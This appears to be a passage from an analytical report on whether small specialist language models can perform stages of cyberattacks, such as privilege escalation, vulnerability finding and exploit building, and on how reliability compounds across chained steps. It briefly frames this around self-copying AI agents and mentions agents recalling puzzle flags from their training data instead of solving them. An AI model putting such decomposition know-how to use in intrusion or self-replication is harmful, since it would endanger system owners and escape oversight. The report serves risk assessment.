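With $u = 1/12$ this gives the reported 93.3 percent, and with half the scenarios unfamiliar it would give 60 percent. That calculation relies on only ten attempts at one weakness, and Docker may be unusually hard for a model of this size. Still, the generalist side would predict this pattern. A defender of the specialist view can answer that Docker should be added to the training, which would probably work for Docker but not necessarily for other unfamiliar scenarios.

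The test also favoured the specialist. It started with an account on the machine and a stated goal, and every machine had an exploitable weakness. A real intruder often meets a machine that offers no way to gain higher privileges, and has to recognise this and move on. Normann and colleagues did not measure whether their model can stop in such cases, or how often it reports weaknesses that do not exist.

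The specialist's small size matters more than its low cost. Each success cost about 83 times less than with Claude, but only about 2.2 times less than with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open-weight teacher, which was also more reliable. The teacher's weights take up about 160 gigabytes and the specialist's about 8, so the specialist runs on a single consumer graphics card. If such specialists could also handle the other stages, their small size could ease the shortage of suitable servers that Air and colleagues expect to limit self-copying agents.

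Researchers have also tried to get similar results from small generalists without training them, though this work is not evidence about trained specialists. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tested open-weight models of under about 10 billion parameters with better prompts and supporting software, and found that finding the weakness remained the bottleneck. A system called Perses assigned small models to different roles and reached 87.5 percent on another operating system, FreeBSD, but Phung and colleagues caution that its builders had largely handcrafted a limited set of weaknesses.

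### Specialists for whole break-ins

Privilege escalation is one stage of penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Two other groups have trained models for the whole process. Both groups used AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks, of which 22 are teaching exercises and 11 involve real, published flaws, some of them famous.

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 8 billion parameters. They collected more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines and cut them into about 14,000 steps, each with a thought, a command and the result. The walkthroughs didn't record what the experts were thinking, so another language model wrote plausible thoughts, which people proofread. The first stage of training used reinforcement learning, but the check only compared text. The model earned most of its reward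 for producing the command the expert had used, with partial credit for a similar one.

In the second stage, the model practised on security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must find a hidden string of characters, the flag. It received $+1$ for the flag, $+0.1$ for each command that ran successfully and $-0.1$ for each that failed. This reward is less strict than the one the Vienna group used, because a model could collect 0.8 over the eight turns of a practice session by running harmless commands without finding the flag.

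Even so, the combination worked better than either stage alone. On AutoPenBench, the base model solved 1 of the 33 tasks. After either stage alone it solved 3, and after both it solved 8, or 24.2 percent. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions, the number solved rose from 3 to 6, or 15 percent of the total. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, which is a looser standard than the Vienna group's per-attempt rates.

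Most of the comparison models dated from 2024, but a few were current in mid-2025. Two of the current ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Opus, solved 9 and 6 tasks on AutoPenBench, and the older GPT-4o solved 7. Kong and colleagues accurately describe their model as ahead of most leading systems, but it solved just one task fewer than the model above it and one more than the model below. The result supports the more modest claim that training brought an 8-billion-parameter model level with much larger general models at a time when none of them performed well.

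Plain imitation of the walkthroughs did not improve this model, which still solved 1 task, whereas worked examples nearly doubled the Vienna specialist's success rate. A plausible reason is that published walkthroughs mostly record the path that worked, with the reasoning filled in afterwards, while the Vienna examples came from a teacher searching under the same conditions as its student.

Phung and colleagues scored much higher with imitation alone. They trained Qwen3-32B, which is small only compared with frontier models, on write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines and other security material. The tuned model completed 24 of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks, while the untuned version completed 10. On the 11 tasks with real-world vulnerabilities, tuning raised the number completed from 3 to 6.

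Training explains only part of the gap between xOffense's 72.72 percent and Pentest-R1's 24.2 percent. The untuned Qwen3-32B solved 3 or 4 AutoPenBench tasks in tests by Kong and colleagues, but 10 in tests by Phung and colleagues, who used different software around the model and different test rules. The xOffense scaffold provides much of an attack's structure. It divides the work into surveying the target, scanning for weaknesses and exploiting them, keeps a graph of which tasks depend on which, looks up techniques in a library of hacking guides, and prompts the model for a new plan when a task fails. A person provides the target's address and the objective.

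The rival models in that study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also old, both dating from 2024. The Llama results came from two other scaffolds, so they compare whole systems more than models. Phung and colleagues write that their training data did not overlap with the tests, but they do not explain how they checked. VulnHub, a site that distributes deliberately vulnerable machines, supplied some of the training write-ups and all the machines in their second benchmark. On two of those machines, the tuned model with access to the library completed every sub-task in its best run. It may have generalised from other machines, but it is at least as likely that its training data covered these two.

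The tuned model was less consistent than its headline result suggests. It completed 79.17 percent of AutoPenBench's sub-tasks at least once in five runs, but 60.94 percent when every run counted.

### Scores for written answers

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that small specialists can consistently match or exceed much larger general models at lower cost. One of its main examples is CIPHER, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 300 write-ups of practice machines. CIPHER outscored Llama-3-70B, a model ten times its size, on FARR Flow, a benchmark of penetration-testing reasoning. The survey's figure for the Vienna specialist, 95.8 percent, apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper on that model.

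CIPHER is much weaker evidence about autonomous action. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes it as a chatbot that gives expert guidance to a beginner, and says its developers' benchmark measures the accuracy of such a chatbot's responses. The beginner supplies the access, types the commands and notices when something has gone wrong. He et al. say in one place that CIPHER outperforms Llama-3-70B and in another that the two perform equally well. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, was not the strongest general model available even then.

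A model can answer questions about a task well and still perform the task poorly. According to the same survey, GPT-4o correctly answered 87.83 percent of multiple-choice questions about security competitions but solved only 19.5 percent of actual puzzles. Giving it reference material to consult raised that to 36.5 percent. A specialist tuned on write-ups might gain the missing knowledge and still solve few puzzles, and a benchmark like FARR Flow could not detect that weakness.

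The survey's main examples also rely on weak comparisons. CIPHER and xOffense beat general models that were already old or had never been the strongest of their kind. The specialist scored slightly below the best generalist in the Vienna study and on AutoPenBench in *Pentest-R1*, which both included more recent general models.

### Coding and browsing as parts of an attack

Coding during an intrusion mostly means writing commands and short scripts. Penetron, a 2026 specialist described by He and colleagues, translates plain-language requests into commands for Kali Linux, a version of Linux equipped for security testing. Its developers trained it on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its commands were identical to the reference answers more often than those of models with ten times as many parameters.

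Exact match is easy to automate, which suits the training method, but it compares only the text of commands. A different command counts as wrong even if it would have worked, and a matching command gets full credit without being run. The request also contains the goal. Whoever writes "list the services on this machine" has already decided the next step, so the specialist's job is small and well defined. Penetron is therefore good evidence that a specialist can serve as part of an executor, but it doesn't show whether one could decide what to execute.

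Security puzzles test coding more fully, since the solver has to analyse programs or break weak encryption to produce the flag. One group fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on practice sessions built from 6,188 solutions that competitors published after 543 competitions. In these sessions, one model generated the steps and another simulated the computer's replies, so the training needed no real machines. The tuned model gained 13.1 percentage points across three puzzle benchmarks and performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024. This is better evidence than an exact-match score because producing the flag requires action. A person still chose each puzzle and made sure it could be solved.

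Such puzzle scores have lost some credibility. When researchers ran the same agents on a fixed set of puzzles and in live competitions, they found 71 cases in which an agent had recalled a flag from its training data instead of solving the puzzle. He and colleagues report that success fell by 29 percent once those cases were removed. The risk of such recall is greater for a specialist trained on published solutions, because the test puzzles may come from the same competitions as its training data. The survey calls for standard rules to keep test puzzles and training data separate.

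Research on attacks provides much less evidence about browsing. The three systems that He and colleagues classify as specific to web applications all use general models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, without special training. The tuned model in xOffense completed 5 of 7 web-security tasks, up from 2 before training, but it attacked the websites with command-line tools. Phung and colleagues list browser control as future work. Renting a server or opening an account requires navigating an unfamiliar sign-up process, which a program that scans a website for flaws does not have to do.

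Some of that browsing should suit the training method, because a completed purchase or a new account leaves a record that software can check. Searching the web for a promising victim does not. The survey by He and colleagues covered only penetration testing, so it would have missed specialists built for everyday web navigation or software engineering. Their absence from the survey is not evidence that they perform badly.

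The evidence that specialists are capable is strongest for exploitation, particularly for one stage of an attack, in which the model uses known kinds of weakness it has practised on and starts with access someone else has obtained. In coding, specialists have written commands and solved puzzles set by others, though it is unclear how much they relied on memory. The attack studies have not shown that a specialist can browse. In all these studies, a person or a scaffold still had to choose the target and the goal. In the best-controlled study, a model that never failed on familiar weaknesses failed eight times in ten on a new one.

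## Finding and exploiting a software flaw in separate stages

Every practice machine in the Vienna study had a weakness, so the model only had to work out which one, but real software may not have a weakness to find. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model that it said had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had built working attacks for a number of them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so they could fix important software first. Within days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis once somebody had divided up the work. Because the two companies were discussing the same flaws, their dispute is an unusually close test of decomposition.

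### Five tasks, one model

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Stanislav Fort, divides the work into five tasks: searching a codebase for the parts worth examining, recognising a flaw in a given piece of code, rejecting false alarms, writing a patch and, optionally, building a working attack (an exploit). Fort argues that these tasks require very different levels of ability and that Anthropic's announcement blended them into one.

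Anthropic had also divided the work, using a simple scaffold that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Mythos first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. Ordinary software that detects memory errors confirmed many of the findings, and a final copy of Mythos discarded reports that were correct but unimportant. One general model filled every role, so we can't tell from its success how much ability each role needed.

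Most of the cost was in the search. Anthropic spent under $20,000 running the scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Those runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

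### AISLE's test on isolated code

Mythos had used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, to gain full control of a server. Fort skipped the search for the flaw and gave the function containing it to eight small or cheap models. He explained what the function did and which value came from the network, then asked for an assessment. The models had no tools, and each answered once. All eight recognised the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20B, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

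The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it arises from several mistakes that are harmless on their own. Only GPT-OSS-120B recovered the full reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired FreeBSD function and reported that the model still labeled it as flawed. Fort then retested the models on both the flawed and repaired versions, usually three times each. Fort assigned the OpenBSD grades himself.

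| Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD reasoning | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Recognised | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | Recognised | A- | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Recognised | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Recognised | B- | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Recognised | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Recognised | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral | Recognised | D | 1 of 3 |
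| Qwen3 32B | Recognised | F | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time, whether or not the code contained one, so their verdicts alone did not indicate whether it did. Their explanations were more informative on the flawed version, where they identified the actual mistake and worked out roughly how serious it was. On the repaired version, they made up false technical arguments. Of the six models that completed all three runs, only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time.

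Qwen3 32B did worst on the OpenBSD flaw and second best on the repaired code. Its accuracy may vary with the code it is given, which is how Fort interprets the results as a whole. Or it may just be more likely than the others to label code safe, which would improve its results on the repaired code but make it miss real flaws.

These models are mostly generalists, and some are cheap but not small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, though it uses 37 billion at a time. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, is the only one built specifically for code. It did poorly on both harder tests, but nobody had trained it to find security flaws. The experiment therefore shows what cheap general models can do with one part of the work, but gives little evidence about narrow specialists like those Normann and colleagues trained.

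### What isolating the code removes

A model that receives one function does not have to search the codebase for it. The request itself is also a hint, because people rarely ask for a security assessment of a single operating system function unless they suspect a problem. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained further hints, such as a suggestion to consider how certain numbers behave at their limits, and that his results are an upper bound on what the same models would do in a fully autonomous search. He responds that a good scaffold would narrow the task in the same way by dividing the code and asking about each piece.

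That reply deals with the search but leaves the false alarms, which become more numerous as the scaffold asks about more pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a real flaw. A model recognises all 10, and it also raises a false alarm on 30 percent of the sound functions. The number of functions it reports is

$$10 + 0.3 \times 9{,}990 = 3{,}007.$$

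About 3,000 of these are false alarms, so only one report in 300 is real. For half of the reports to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, even if every real flaw were still detected. Fort's models were wrong in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired function, but that code closely resembles flawed code, so ordinary functions would presumably set off fewer false alarms.

Further checks can reduce the number of reports. If five more passes each let through 30 percent of the remaining false alarms, about 7 would be left. If each pass also discarded 10 percent of the remaining real flaws, about 6 of the 10 would be left. This calculation assumes that the passes make independent mistakes, but three of Fort's models made the same mistake on the repaired function every time, so asking them again would not have removed that false alarm.

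### Tests with less help

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, withheld the hints. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked each model to find the vulnerability, eight times per file. Three were frontier models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classes the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. No run fully explained either flaw, and by Semgrep's tables, only 3 of 80 named the right function as the main finding.

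When Semgrep supplied only the function, again without hints, the models did much better. All three frontier models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in seven. None got full marks, because none worked out how large the resulting error could be, which Semgrep also required. On the OpenBSD function, Opus and Qwen each explained the flaw fully in one run, and Gemini missed it every time.

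Semgrep's summary that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is therefore too strong for FreeBSD, where a model needed to see the right function but didn't need to be told what was wrong with it. Semgrep argues more convincingly that finding a known flaw again means little unless the tester also counts false alarms.

A scaffold can do much of the isolating by itself. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in which a model planned how to split a file, and separate copies of the model then examined one piece each. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts this way, but missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The two tests used different tools and graders, so splitting the file may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4 failed all three attempts on OpenBSD in the same scaffold, so splitting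 does not make up for every difference between models. Vidoc, another security vendor, does not count the false alarms from the other pieces.

An academic test had less favourable results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, with tools for reading the source code but no hints. Only 6 of 54 attempts found the intended flaw, and none found the one in OpenBSD. GPT-5.5 made five of the six successful attempts, and a Claude model made the other. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, which was about a year old, so the Claude result probably understates what current models could do.

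The models in that test usually settled too early on a plausible suspicion elsewhere in the file. Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidates, more than either of the other models, but none matched the target flaws, including the FreeBSD flaw it had recognised in Fort's test. Some of those candidates might be other real flaws, and David and Gervais included no files known to be sound, so their test can't measure false alarms. It does show that a model can understand a flaw when someone points to it and still fail to pick it out of many suspicious-looking lines.

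The programmer antirez goes further and argues that weak models never understood the OpenBSD flaw. In his view, they recognise the outward signs of familiar mistakes and sometimes name the right ones by luck, but don't see how the mistakes combine. He says he confirmed this with GPT-OSS-120B, which Fort gave an A+. In one of Semgrep's runs that fits his description, DeepSeek mentioned every component of the flaw and got a full score from the automatic grader, but concluded that the code was safe.

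If antirez is right, running a cheap model more often will not close the gap. A model with a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw per run has a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 300 independent runs, since $1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$, but if the chance is zero, more runs won't help. Fort's single graded answer was obtained with a hint about the numbers involved, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-120B's chance without a hint is small or zero.

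### AISLE's answer

AISLE then tested the search directly. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, without ranking the files first. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times, during which it can search the rest of the code for evidence. A fixed program runs these steps, and no model decides where to look next.

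He ran this with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort and his colleagues then examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, using stronger coding assistants and their own judgement, and reported several real defects. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The computing for this scan, one of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100, excluding people's time.

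The scanner also did better on the repaired FreeBSD code. GPT-OSS-20B, which had been wrong every time, now did not report the old flaw in any of the three runs. But the number of runs in which it detected the real flaw fell from three out of three to two, and the number for Qwen3 32B fell to one. The models also read a whole file this time, so the stricter review may not explain the whole drop. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full product had found, and he reports no result for the old OpenBSD flaw.

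In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner with two small open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. Both models missed it on the first run. When he scanned that file repeatedly, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw 17 times out of 17, so its first miss was bad luck, while GPT-OSS-20B found it and kept it through review in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's run ended with 30 findings, and clearbluejar checked them all against the source code. Only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw he was looking for.

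He then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This reduced the 30 findings to 5, and in a separate check it kept the famous flaw all five times. The narrow, well-chosen question helped a small model reject many of its own mistakes. The remaining five findings still needed checking by hand, and clearbluejar does not say whether the one real defect was among them.

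AISLE has since tested cheap models more widely. *HoF-Bench* (2026) contains 95 flaws that the company's product had found in eight projects. A minimal scanner using small or inexpensive models, given the right files but no hints, found up to 65 of them (68 percent). The flaws that every model missed were mostly in infrastructure software written in C, the language also used for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Because the benchmark includes only flaws that AISLE's own system found, it leaves out those that such systems tend to miss, and the rate for flaws in general is probably lower than 68 percent.

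The company's main reply to its critics is that its full product finds new flaws in heavily examined software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort cites three catalogued flaws in FreeBSD, found after Anthropic's showcase flaw was repaired, and 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library. The software's maintainers confirmed these flaws, which makes them much stronger evidence than a test on flaws that were already known.

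AISLE's discoveries are evidence about its product, not about the small models in Fort's experiments. AISLE says it has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and that specialists carefully tune and arrange them, but it doesn't say which model did what in each discovery. The article is also plainly an advertisement. Fort's company sells the surrounding system, so it benefits from his conclusion that the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic benefits from the opposite view. The number of catalogued flaws depends on where and how long each company searched, so it can't be used to tell which system is better.

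### From a flaw to a working attack

The two sides disagree less about exploiting flaws. Fort claims to match Mythos at finding flaws but expressly does not claim to match it at exploiting them. Semgrep's *Mythos* also says the model advanced most in exploiting them.

In his first experiment, Fort told seven of the models which of FreeBSD's usual protections were missing and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. All seven answered yes and outlined a suitable approach. He then raised a practical obstacle that Mythos had encountered: its planned attack was several times larger than the space the flaw allowed. None of the models found Mythos's solution. Several proposed alternatives, and Fort thought one might be more practical, but neither he nor the models tested any of them on a running system, so these plans are much weaker evidence than a working attack would be.

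Fort had also done part of the job by listing the missing protections. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have expected those protections to stop the attack, and that only an attempt to exploit the flaw showed otherwise. According to their account of another company's test, Opus 4.6 could also exploit the flaw, but it needed human guidance. A person can therefore supply the skill a model lacks, as in other cases of misuse.

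Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser most clearly separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, and all 112 that Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers were real. But when Anthropic asked it to turn the flaws it had found in one component into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working attacks. Even Mythos found more flaws than it could exploit, and several thousand scans of the Linux kernel led to no working remote attacks.

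Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos specifically to build exploits and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This favours the generalist side, but it is only an account of how one model became good at exploits. Software can easily check whether an attack works, so building exploits suits the kind of reinforcement learning that made the Vienna model good at privilege escalation. Nobody in this dispute tested a specialist trained to build exploits of this difficulty.

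An attacker may also be able to skip the earlier tasks. Once a developer publishes a repair, the flaw is public, and many machines stay vulnerable until their owners install the repair. Anthropic gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and built working attacks for more than half of them. The people who broke into Equifax also used a flaw that a public warning had already named. Help with finding flaws would have added little for them, but an attacker without a ready-made tool would benefit greatly from help building one.

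### Which tasks came apart

Search was the stage that separated most cleanly from the others. An ordinary program can give a model one file at a time, and models are now cheap enough to run on every file, although they may still miss a flaw that depends on distant parts of the code. Recognition separated well for the FreeBSD flaw, which is visible within one function, but there is only poor evidence that cheap models can recognise the OpenBSD flaw without hints.

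Rejecting false alarms was harder to separate, because it often requires the skills needed to build an attack. The surest way to show that a flaw is real is to make the program fail. Ordinary software can confirm failures caused by memory errors, which is why Anthropic had so few false alarms of that kind, but someone still has to devise the input that triggers the failure. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, usually produce no such automatic signal. Even with Mythos, people had to do much of the checking. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's 23,019 candidate flaws by late May 2026 and judged 90.8 percent of the reviewed flaws to be real.

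Patching is separate from attacking because an attacker does not need to do it. It is unclear whether cheap models can patch reliably, because Fort did not test this, though GPT-OSS-120B did propose a repair for OpenBSD close to the real one. By the same date, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of Mythos's findings and had put 97 fixes into their software. Building an attack is also a separate skill from finding flaws, since Opus 4.6 was good at finding them but bad at exploiting them. Building an attack is the only task for which no cheap model in the dispute produced a working result.

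## How reliability changes when skills are chained

The models in the Mythos dispute mostly faced one task at a time. An intruder has to complete many tasks in a row, and a system that usually succeeds at each one can still fail at the full sequence most of the time. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect is and which of a specialist team's weaknesses extra attempts can offset.

### Multiplying the steps

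Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, a system succeeds at each with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is

$$P = p^n.$$

AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company that takes 32 steps. A system that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete all 32 about 19 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time would complete them about 73 percent of the time. Testing the skills separately would show a gap of four points between the two systems, even though one completes the attack almost four times as often.

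Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how many steps a system can take before its chance of success drops to some level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, a chain can have about 14 steps at 95 percent reliability per step, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Small gains near 100 percent therefore allow much longer chains. This supports the specialist view, since narrow training can produce such gains with few resources. But the gains help only if every step has them. If 31 steps succeed 99.9 percent of the time and one succeeds 20 percent of the time, as the Vienna specialist did on Docker, the whole attack succeeds only 19 percent of the time.

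The formula also depends on what someone counts as a step. If each of the 32 steps is really two smaller ones, the same attack has 64 steps at about 97.5 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring a task by the time a person would need for it. He used METR's results for general models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, security and machine learning. METR summarises each model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, so that a horizon of $h$ behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

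$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take humans 59 minutes. A constant failure rate implies an 80 percent success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR measured that success rate at 15 minutes. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

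### Whether the failure rate stays constant

METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. A more flexible curve had fitted the data better,

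$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale, $k = 1$ means a constant failure rate and $k < 1$ means that failure becomes less likely the longer an attempt has survived. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, long attacks would succeed more often than a constant rate suggests.

The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. If so, this would count against teams of specialists.

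That argument depends on the failure rate declining within a single task, which METR's curve cannot show. Suppose half the tasks in a set are easy, with a 1 percent chance of failure in every ten minutes, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. In the first ten minutes, 25.5 percent of attempts fail. In the next ten, only 17 percent of the survivors fail, because most of them are working on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out even a failure rate that rises within a task.

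Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's reanalysis of them found no evidence of a declining failure rate, and for five frontier models in the older of METR's two data releases it suggested a rising one. The result depends on assumptions that Zhao admits cannot be checked against the data. A rising rate may mean that errors compound, or only that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model. Either way, the argument that fresh agents are at a disadvantage has lost its main support, and a constant rate remains a reasonable first guess.

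### Noticing and repairing a failed step

The formula $p^n$ allows no second chances. If a system notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failures, the success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)r.$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$ and the system recovers from a failed step with probability $r = 0.8$, the effective success rate per step is 99 percent, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 19 to 73 percent. Good recovery can therefore let a team of mediocre specialists match a team of excellent specialists that cannot recover from failures.

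Estimates of $r$ vary widely with the kind of failure. In the Fudan study, Llama 3.3-70B recovered from 90 percent of failures, mostly routine installation problems, which would give a success rate of 85 percent over 32 steps. *MASIF* (2026) examined local errors in systems of cooperating agents. The agent concerned corrected 20.3 percent of the errors and worked around another 14.3 percent. Taking $r$ as the sum of the two, 34.6 percent, gives a success rate of about 35 percent over 32 steps. This is probably too low, since some of the other errors did no harm for trivial reasons, such as a mechanical retry or luck.

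A system also has to detect the failure in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original error and found a median of five recorded hops between the error and its first visible symptom. Often, one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90 percent of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, the agents had not used recorded evidence that contradicted the error. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot be used to estimate $r$. It suggests that recovery often requires connecting a strange result with an assumption made several steps earlier. A specialist that receives only the previous specialist's output may have no access to that assumption.

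Sinha and colleagues studied how errors affect later steps. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all models except the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

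To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models did better with long, error-free records but still showed self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, at least in the Qwen3 family.

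Self-conditioning undermines the recovery formula, which assumes that a system returns to its usual success rate after a repair. A model that has just failed three times, with those failures still in its context, may be least reliable when the task most requires a different approach. Self-conditioning does not change $p^n$, because there the first mistake has already ended the attempt.

The test is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of those runs, depending on the benchmark, showed something similar. None of their models was a narrow specialist, and they note that training for a particular task might change the result.

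Dividing the work among specialists may help here. The model lasted much longer when it was shown only its most recent turns, and a specialist called in for one step also starts with a clean record. But dropping the earlier turns was safe because the running total contained everything the model needed from them, whereas an intruder may need a password that turned up 20 steps ago. Software can store the password, but only if something recognised it as worth keeping.

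### Voting on each step

A system can also ask for several answers and take the majority. If three independent tries each succeed with probability $p$, and success requires at least two correct answers, the chance per step is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

At 95 percent this gives about 99.3 percent, and 79 percent over 32 steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea much further with GPT-4.1-mini, a small generalist. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. General models that had to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks.

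The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model. It saw the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position that would result. The system kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

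About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong. At that rate, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. By the formula, requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to about 35 percent, and requiring three raises it to 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

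This is the most impressive result for extreme decomposition, and the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover the steps. Each position has one correct next move under that strategy, and a simple program can check it. The researchers used such a program to measure error rates before the full run. During the run, the system only counted identical answers, which works because two correct answers look the same. The position is also fully visible and does not change while the copies of the model vote.

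An intruder lacks most of these advantages. Nobody knows the number of steps beforehand, part of the network is hidden, and two different commands may both be right, which would split the vote. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, or discovering a plan, which they leave largely to future work. In a preliminary experiment, copies of the same model also proposed and voted on ways to split up multiplication problems, and the system solved problems with five- and six-digit numbers at high rates. This is a first step towards automatic decomposition, though the rules of multiplication are fixed.

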